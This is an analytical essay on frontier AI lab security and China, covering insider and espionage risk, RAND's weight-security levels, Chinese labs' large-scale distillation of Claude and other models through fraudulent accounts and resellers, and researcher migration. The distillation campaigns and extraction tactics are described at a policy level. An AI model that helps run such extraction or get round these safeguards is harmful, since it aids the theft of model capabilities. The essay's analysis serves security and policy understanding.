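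In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access, on the day the company released it to a limited set of customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses at the company that year. Copying the model's weights would have been much more serious, because Anthropic can cut off a user but can't take back a file. In October the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through weaknesses in other companies' products, and called it the scariest of that season's hacks (*AI #192*, 2026). The testers were looking for weaknesses and did no harm, but they could have read the kind of information that the OpenAI hacker saw in 2023.

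### The Nvidia affair

On 13 November 2026 Fortune ran a headline about "China's AI espionage scandal". The phrase seems to refer to the affair that had just led to Jensen Huang losing his job as chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train advanced models. Ma reports that Huang had admitted to a romantic relationship with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited an executive at Megaspeed, a data-centre company, and that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets or national security.

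The officials and the board could both be right. The head of Nvidia might talk about customers, sales plans or conversations in Washington, all of which would interest Beijing, without giving away a chip design. No public evidence so far shows that any engineering secret reached China this way. Huang was out of the job only briefly. By late November, President Trump had intervened to have him reinstated after a sharp fall in the stock market, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

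The affair also differs from the usual insider case because nobody has accused Huang of knowingly helping a spy. A company can limit which files a junior engineer opens, and security staff can question them about a suspicious friendship. Both are much harder to do with a chief executive. O'Neill told Fortune that by the time a security professional raises concerns, the executive may be too emotionally involved to listen.

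### What a 90 percent chance of spies would mean

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has said he is 90 percent sure that there are Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported the remark on 7 October 2026, and it appears to come from an interview on the PBD Podcast, an American talk show. According to the newspaper's summary, Coxon also argued that China can hack American AI companies and steal their technology, which is a reason to think China could have spies at the labs but not evidence that it does.

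Coxon, 27, resigned in September with a widely reported warning about the dangers of AI. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, notes that he hadn't been at Anthropic long enough for his shares to vest. He worked as a researcher at one of the two companies for a fairly short time, so his 90 percent is best read as a statement of personal confidence.

It may still be right, because a large company needs only a very small rate of spying to have at least one spy. Suppose that each of n people has the same chance p of being a spy, and that one person's choice doesn't affect another's. The chance that nobody is a spy is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

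chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a company of 5,000 people, this comes to 90% when p is about 0.046%, or one person in roughly 2,200, so someone could agree with Coxon and still think that almost every employee was entirely loyal. His estimate also doesn't address what a spy could access. An agent in the sales department would make the claim true but might never see a training method.

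#### Fewer people with access

The number of people who have access to a secret matters more than the size of the company. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being recruited and 1,000 people have access, the chance that at least one is recruited is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If 50 people have access, it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 5%.

This is a strong argument for limiting access, and RAND, an American research institute that advises the government on security, lists cutting the number of people with access to weights among the steps a lab can take right away. But the sum holds only if each person's chance stays the same when the group shrinks. A spy agency that knew which 50 people had access could give each of them far more attention. If that raised each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance would be 39%. At 2%, it would be back to 64%.

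I doubt it would go that far in practice. The agency first has to find out who the 50 are, and a lab can look after 50 people much better than 1,000. It can pay them well, train them to recognise recruitment attempts, and notice when one of them opens files unrelated to their work.

The 0.1% is also only an illustration, and its meaning depends on the period it covers. If it is each person's chance of being recruited in a given year, a group of 50 has a 22% chance of at least one recruit over five years, even if nobody leaves. The number of people who know the secrets would usually be larger than the current group, because people who have moved to other jobs still remember what they learned.

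#### Screening everyone

A company could instead screen its whole staff for spies, for example with software that looks for unusual behaviour on its network. Suppose 5 of 5,000 employees are spies, and the screen catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Other employees | about 100 | about 4,895 | 4,995 |

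The screen flags four of the five agents and about 100 innocent people. Only about one flagged employee in 26 is an agent, even though the screen is right about 98% of the time. Innocent people outnumber agents by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them means that far more innocent people than agents are flagged.

Such a screen is useful if flagging someone leads to a second look, because investigators would have 104 people to consider instead of 5,000. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about three agents and two innocent people would remain. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both checks would probably flag an engineer who has good reasons for working odd hours and downloading a lot.

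The screen does harm if the company dismisses people or removes their access as soon as it flags them. The company would lose about 25 honest people for each spy, and the remaining employees might stop reporting contacts that could make them look suspicious.

Real methods may do worse than this. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, gives a similar example of 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. A lie detector sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A threshold that failed only about 40 innocent people would let eight of the ten spies pass.

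### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for comparing labs' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular). They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab to get a model's weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and estimated how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. They also described five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level before.

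| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
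| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets in the table are small compared with what the companies involved spend. Even a billion-dollar operation would cost about a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. A government that badly wanted a leading model could easily decide that stealing it was worth the money.

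A lab at Level 3 should be able to stop an insider who is acting alone or selling to criminals. Stopping an insider backed by a state takes Level 4 or 5, because the state can provide skilled hackers, money and years of patience. Even Level 5 does not guarantee success. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for data centres, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the world's most capable institutions.

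### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In early December 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to reach Level 3, based on a Financial Times report of 4 December about confidential security assessments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newspaper's wording more exactly, saying that two people familiar with the matter had placed both companies "at or just below" Level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further, telling the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level.

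Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and objected that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The complaint about precision is reasonable, since an outsider can miss a defence as easily as a weakness. But it matters less to the main conclusion, because Anthropic had said much the same itself. In its August risk report, the company called its security insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together software flaws nobody else knows about, and it said that no other frontier developer could stop them either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, was glad that it had disclosed so much it could have kept to itself, but found some of the contents alarming.

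*Closing the AI Security Gap* similarly puts frontier labs at about Level 3. Whether they are at Level 3 or just below it matters for stopping a criminal gang, but very little for stopping a Chinese or Russian intelligence service, which would require at least one full level more. Ryan Greenblatt likewise expects that labs won't be able to protect the most important models in time.

These assessments concern what an attacker could do, so they are not evidence that China has stolen a model. A state able to steal one might hold back because discovery would damage its interests, or because published models and ordinary hiring already give it much of what it wants.

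The labs could raise their level of security, but doing so would slow their work as well as cost money. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen recommends cutting the most sensitive systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Researchers work faster when they can open one another's code and test ideas on the newest model. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that some developers still kept copies of model weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though the speaker expected them to move the files into data centres.

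A lab that gives up some speed for security may fall behind rivals that don't. This is one reason Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A requirement on every American lab would slow them all relative to Chinese labs, so it would help the American lead only if it prevented thefts that would have reduced the lead by more than the requirement did. Rosen also wants the government to share classified warnings and expertise, which would take none of the researchers' time.

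Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used RAND's scale to set security goals. As of 2025, it recommended levels ranging from about Level 2 for some risky abilities to about Level 4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. It gave few details about how the company would reach those levels.

### Hiring former spies

The labs are hiring people who used to work against foreign intelligence services. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled using data from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

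The numbers more than doubled in a year at both labs, although the labs were also growing quickly. The figures are for new hires, not team size, and they depend on which jobs count as counterintelligence. They might or might not include an investigator who mostly handles customer fraud. Even so, 33 new specialists is a lot for one company, and demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

Senior appointments started earlier. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic set up an advisory council in 2025 that includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. These people know how a foreign intelligence service would recruit an engineer, and they may get warnings from the government sooner than a stranger could. It is not publicly known whether the new teams have caught anyone.

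Constantin, summarising another Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separates visitors' meeting rooms from private ones. Meta's most advanced AI group works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers saw the recording device as a reason for tighter limits on what employees can access.

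A model's weights are one file, which a lab can keep on a few machines that log everyone who accesses it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research findings, by contrast, are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a spy can sometimes get one from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A lab might reach Level 4 for its weights and still lose its training methods to someone who overheard a meeting or hid a microphone in the conference room. The RAND paper lists 44 ways to attack research findings and proposes five levels of protection for them, to match the five for weights.

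To protect a finding properly, a lab would have to decide who needs it before anyone knows where it will be useful. An engineer who could have improved the method might never hear of it. Aschenbrenner's guess that only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough suggests that a lab could restrict access to its largest breakthroughs, but it could hardly do the same for every small improvement.

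## Catching up without an insider: copying outputs, reading papers and independent work

An insider is most useful to a rival that can't learn the same thing any other way. Chinese labs can learn a great deal without one by querying American models over the internet, reading published research, and running their own experiments.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. In the original form, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Customers of Claude or GPT can't see those probabilities, so labs now send the teacher many questions, save its replies, discard the poor ones and train the student on the rest.

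AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example of copying outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built a bilingual set of 10,750 examples, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

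Training on another model's written reasoning can help much more than training on final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on school-level maths problems. The model solved under 1% of them before training and 3% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning written by Gemini, Claude or GPT models, it solved between 52% and 55%. The benefit was much smaller on a harder set of problems, where it solved 11% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on reasoning.

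Distillation therefore gives a lab training data that passes on some of the teacher model's skills and habits. It doesn't give the lab the teacher's weights, the methods its makers used or the design of their chips. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but can't be used to steal a whole model. The lab still needs a pre-trained model of its own and the compute to train it further.

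They also need reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model learns mainly from its own attempts, so another model's answers are of little use at this stage. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that copied examples mostly give a model a good start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has practical experience with the method but some interest in defending it.

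### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the total down by company:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics |
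| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and request metadata, and in DeepSeek's case the metadata led to specific researchers. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

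Outsiders can't check these records, and Anthropic used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, so Anthropic is unlikely to have misread its logs.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert estimates that the sixteen million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens (word fragments), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Most of the tokens went to MiniMax. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training, so MiniMax's share could have improved its models noticeably. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

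### The September advisory

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

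The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that runs a large campaign wants the data, but the campaign's size doesn't measure how much the data improved its models. Some of the details are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original R1 came out in January. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates would be wrong.

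They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

Kimi K3 writes like a Claude model. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether leading models could tell who or what had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was fairly good at recognising early Kimi models, but it attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. This supports the claim that Moonshot and Z.ai trained on Claude's writing, though a model can pick up a style without gaining much ability. Fable 5.2 also attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, made by the American company xAI, to GPT. Either xAI has trained on GPT's outputs too, or style is a poor guide to which model's outputs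 another model was trained on.

Statistical tests for distillation have a similar weakness. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) validated its test on the assumption that a student model has one teacher. Real models may have several, and those teachers may have learned from one another.

### The Chinese reply and the law

After the White House made similar accusations in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander" (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

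Distillation is a standard technique. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The American complaint is about using fake accounts to distil models and about training competing products on the results.

Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, so a company that does this may be in breach of contract. It is much less clear whether it has also stolen a trade secret. US law lets people study a product to learn how it works, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and opening accounts under false names could count as misrepresentation. Claude's answers are hardly secret, since Anthropic sells them to the public. Reasoning that a company hides from its customers is more likely to qualify. Toner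 suggests that a rival might also acquire trade secrets improperly by using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data.

Even a strong legal claim would be hard to enforce against a company in China. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough to deal with large state-linked campaigns.

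#### Two bills in Congress

The House bill, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would use sanctions instead of lawsuits. It would require the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would then vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The president could also freeze their American assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

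Under the bill, an attack can involve fake accounts, but it can also be a breach of a company's terms of service if they forbid using the outputs to train another model. American companies would therefore partly decide what counts as an attack, which the Center for Data Innovation considers too broad. As introduced, the bill applies to companies from any foreign country but not to American ones, so a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers without permission could end up on the list.

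A bipartisan group of senators introduced a second bill, the BLADE Act, on 5 August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The government could already use the Entity List without a new law. By mid-October it had not done so over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

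### Published methods and open models

Chinese labs also develop their own methods and publish many of them, so American labs can use them. Three of DeepSeek's methods are good examples.

The first, from early 2024, reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Labs had often trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem, so that they could reward answers that beat the estimate. DeepSeek instead had the model answer the same question several times and rewarded the answers that scored above the group's average, so it didn't need the second network.

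The second saves memory. While a language model writes, it stores information about all the earlier words, which takes up a lot of space on the chips in a long conversation. DeepSeek found a way to compress that information, and reported in May 2024 that its new model needed 93% less memory for it than its previous one.

The third is the most relevant to the dispute over copying. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an experimental version trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some examples when training the version it released. The experiment shows that a lab can produce strong reasoning without first collecting a rival's reasoning. It doesn't rule out all copying, since the underlying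 model had learned from web pages, some of which contain ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that such models were possible, though it hadn't published its method.

Epoch AI points out that many of the most notable innovations, such as modern transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute. Much of DeepSeek's best-known work makes existing kinds of model cheaper to train or run. That focus is sensible for a lab short of chips, and the methods are also useful to labs that have plenty.

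American developers also borrow from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling itself, then used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Moonshot's terms allowed this, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of what it learned may have reached Inkling lawfully. Other Chinese labs can also learn from Kimi this way, without opening fake accounts.

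### Does copying explain the steady gap?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials, argues that distillation explains how Chinese labs keep up better than independent innovation does. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He describes a repeated cycle in which an American company releases a model, Chinese labs distil it, and they release their own a few months later. He adds that China lacks both the chips and the concentration of talent to compete with the best American developers, so without distillation the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

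Toner disagrees. She told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much. She also said Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". The same disagreement came up around the Chengdu talks. A US official said Washington regarded industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

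A steady lag is weak evidence for Mahmood's view, because it could have many causes. A lab that read every American paper six months late would stay about six months behind. A lab that copied nothing would also have a steady lag if its effective compute stayed at the same fraction of the leader's and both grew at a steady rate. His point about chips is stronger, since the difference in compute suggests a longer lag than the measured one. Distillation could explain the discrepancy, but so could errors in the estimates, and the calculated lag of nearly ten months isn't much longer than the measured seven.

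Some labs probably depend on copying more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, attributes distillation mainly to a shortage of good data. China has no full equivalent of Mercor and other American companies that pay experts to write training examples. Independent labs such as Moonshot and MiniMax therefore need a shortcut, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the parent company's other businesses. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic later reported more exchanges from Alibaba than from any other lab, so labs with large parent companies can still be tempted to copy.

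#### Evidence that would help

Cutting off access would be the most direct test. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards against distillation, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. If Mahmood is right, Chinese models trained after an effective block should fall further behind within a release or two, especially in agentic coding, which all the larger campaigns targeted. If Toner is right, the change should be smaller. Beren and Interconnected both expect Chinese labs to cope, partly by paying Chinese experts for data instead.

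The result could still be hard to interpret. Resellers may find a way around the safeguards, and in November the US government announced further limits on China's access to chips. If Chinese models fell behind in 2027, either the safeguards or the chip limits could be responsible.

A Chinese lab can't distil a model it can't query. If the lab matched a new skill before any American company had offered that skill to customers, copied outputs couldn't explain the match, though a spy or a new employee still could.

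Researchers could also take two copies of a pre-trained model, train only one on a starting set of Claude's reasoning, and then put both through the same reinforcement learning. The difference in their final scores would show how much the copied data helped. *The Distillation Game* covers only the first part of this experiment, with a very small student model. Lambert expects the difference to shrink as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability, but nobody outside the labs can easily afford to check this at full scale.

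Training records would settle the matter for a particular model by showing which copied data went into it and when. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one lab, and expresses hope that the assessments required by the House bill would fill the gap. American companies can tell the government what Chinese labs took from their models, but only the Chinese labs know how they used it.

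## Researchers who move: how many go to China and what they take with them

Chinese labs can also hire people who have worked on American models. These hires can explain which experiments failed, choose between promising ideas and train a team, and a lab can't get any of that by sending questions to Claude. How much American labs lose this way depends on how many researchers move, how senior they are and how recently they had access to secrets.

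### Returning, switching employers and taking secrets

Moving back to China, joining a competitor, taking money from a Chinese talent programme and taking secrets are separate acts, and only taking secrets is a crime in itself. A returnee is a Chinese-born researcher who worked or studied abroad and moved back to China. Many returnees become professors and never compete with a former employer. An engineer who leaves xAI for OpenAI joins a competitor without leaving California. Some Chinese talent programmes pay people who keep their jobs abroad.

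A count of researchers who return to China would leave out Linwei Ding, who was living in California when he accepted a job at one Chinese start-up, founded another, applied to a talent programme in Shanghai and stole Google's files. It would include Yang Zhilin, who moved back to China and founded Moonshot AI, which competes with American labs. Nobody appears to have accused Yang of taking an employer's files.

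### Researchers who were already in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides the best evidence on who leaves. It uses the sample from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a 2020 study of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. The tracker used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. In the sample, 100 researchers had a first degree from China and were at an American university or company in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

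Ten departures from a group of 100 in six years is a rate of about 1.7 percent a year. The sample is small, so the true share who left could easily be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. The two researchers compared only two dates, so someone who spent three years in Beijing and then came back would count as having stayed. Still, the result fits the longer record, in which about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate remained long term.

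Of the ten who left, including Yang, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

Headhunters described a sharper change to the Financial Times in April 2026, with more than 30 relocations in a year, up from a low single-digit number before. The two findings can both be true. At a rate of 1.7 percent a year, about 30 people would leave from a pool of 1,800, and the United States probably has at least 1,800 leading AI researchers from China. The increase from a few moves to more than 30 is harder to dismiss. But headhunters know only about the moves they hear of, and they hear of more when Chinese companies pay them to look. They also benefit if clients think the market is busy. Their count suggests that recruitment picked up after most of the period Sheehan and Zhuang studied, but it is weak evidence of what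 share of researchers leave.

Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou also had booths at NeurIPS to look for returnees, according to KrASIA. Newser's *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes Beijing headhunters approaching Chinese-born engineers at Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon with offers that can often match or beat American pay. But it also says that American companies still generally pay much more. Lizzi Lee, who studies China's economy at the Asia Society, says in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that Silicon Valley pay is often two or three times as high. Perhaps Chinese companies match American offers only for a few people they badly want.

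### Researchers who never leave China

A much larger change has happened among people who might once have gone abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, repeated the tracker's analysis on NeurIPS 2025. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that 41 percent of the researchers worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the United States led by 46 percent to 27 percent.

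It would be easy to read this as an exodus from America, but the study's other figures point elsewhere. The share of the group with a first degree from China rose from 46 to 57 percent. Among these Chinese graduates, the proportion working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), which summarises an article that Damien Ma wrote for the Washington Post. Multiplying the two shares for each year gives the following:

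| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese first degree, working in China | 26% of all researchers | 39% |
| Chinese first degree, working elsewhere | 20% | 18% |
| Other first degree | 54% | 43% |

If the proportion of Chinese graduates working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the figure of 26 percent would still have risen to 32 percent, because more of the researchers came from Chinese universities. So about half of China's gain came from producing more researchers and half from keeping or attracting back more of them. The share of researchers who were Chinese graduates working abroad shrank only slightly, and their number has probably grown, because the conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Chinese graduates' share of the American AI workforce rose by four percentage points over the same period.

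These figures cover only people who publish, so they are a poor guide to who knows secrets. Someone who has spent three years improving Claude without writing a paper isn't in the data. Peking and Tsinghua universities have replaced Google as the top employers, but part of that could be due to Google publishing less. The study also traced only about 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, using self-reported career histories. The 2022 baseline is a little uncertain too. Sheehan and Zhuang give it as 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, so Damien Ma and Yang may have recalculated it.

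### Academics and students

More scientists overall are returning to China than in the past. Times Higher Education reports that researchers at Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions analysed 1.2 million scholars' publications and counted 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. They defined a returnee as an ethnically Chinese scientist whose affiliation moved from overseas to China. Kwan, in *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*, cites a separate count of 11,259 scientists who returned from the United States between 2000 and 2021. Of these, 4,940 left in the last four years, or about 1,200 a year from 2018, compared with about 350 a year before.

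Both counts cover every field, and neither shows how many scientists stayed abroad. If the number of Chinese scientists abroad is growing, more can return each year without the rate of return rising. But some of the increase must reflect a higher rate of return, because the yearly average more than tripled, which is a lot for growth in the number abroad to explain alone. The increase also coincides with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese espionage that began in 2018 and led to widespread investigations of academics of Chinese descent.

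Students return far more often than established researchers. Chinese government figures show that 703,500 students went abroad in 2019 and 580,300 came back. Officials express this as a return rate of 82.5 percent, but it isn't really a rate, because the people who came back had mostly left in earlier years. The figures are consistent with nine in ten Chinese PhDs staying in America, because most students abroad are taking a first degree or a master's, and they go to many countries.

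Stated intentions are even less reliable. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, 59 percent planned to return, up from 38 percent a year earlier. In a survey of Chinese scientists and engineers in the United States in the winter of 2021–22, 61 percent were considering leaving, but 13 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers had left by 2025.

### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

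DeepSeek is a useful test of how much a Chinese lab depends on returnees because it names its contributors. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the contributors to DeepSeek's first five major papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, and found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for just a year.

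A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States trains researchers who leave and that China can now produce frontier researchers without it.

The second lesson has better support than the first. A publication database can easily confuse people with the same name, and several of the 2025 results look like such mistakes. The study places some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a health insurer. It lists a Minghua Zhang at Stony Brook University among the most influential authors, but the well-known professor of that name there is an atmospheric scientist. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth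 between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China.

These mistakes mostly add foreign affiliations that a person never had, so the true share of authors who trained only in China is probably above 53.5 percent. The American-trained group is probably smaller and less distinguished than it looks. The papers' contributors also include data annotators and business staff, so the figures don't cover only researchers.

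Even a few returnees could matter if they taught everyone else. The make-up of DeepSeek's core team is consistent with this. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a much smaller share than among all the authors. The true number may be higher than ten if the database has added foreign affiliations by mistake.

### Why the figures differ

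Each of these findings answers a question about a different group.

| Who | When | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers from China already in the US | 2019 to 2025 | 10 of 100 moved to China | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| Relocations headhunters knew of | Reported April 2026 | More than 30 in a year, from low single digits | Financial Times |
| NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree | 2022 and 2025 | Share working in China rose from 57% to 69% | 凤凰网 |
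| Ethnically Chinese scientists overseas, all fields | 2004 and 2022 | Returnees rose from 31 to 1,409 a year | Times Higher Education |
| DeepSeek authors with known affiliations | Up to 2026 | 53.5% had only been at Chinese institutions | Hoover Institution |
| Chinese students abroad, all levels | 2019 | 82 came back for every 100 who left | Kwan |

Seniority accounts for much of the difference. Someone with a professorship or a job at Google has usually chosen to live in the United States, while a master's student may never have planned to stay. Timing also contributes, because the headhunters were describing a single recent year and Sheehan and Zhuang's average goes back to 2019.

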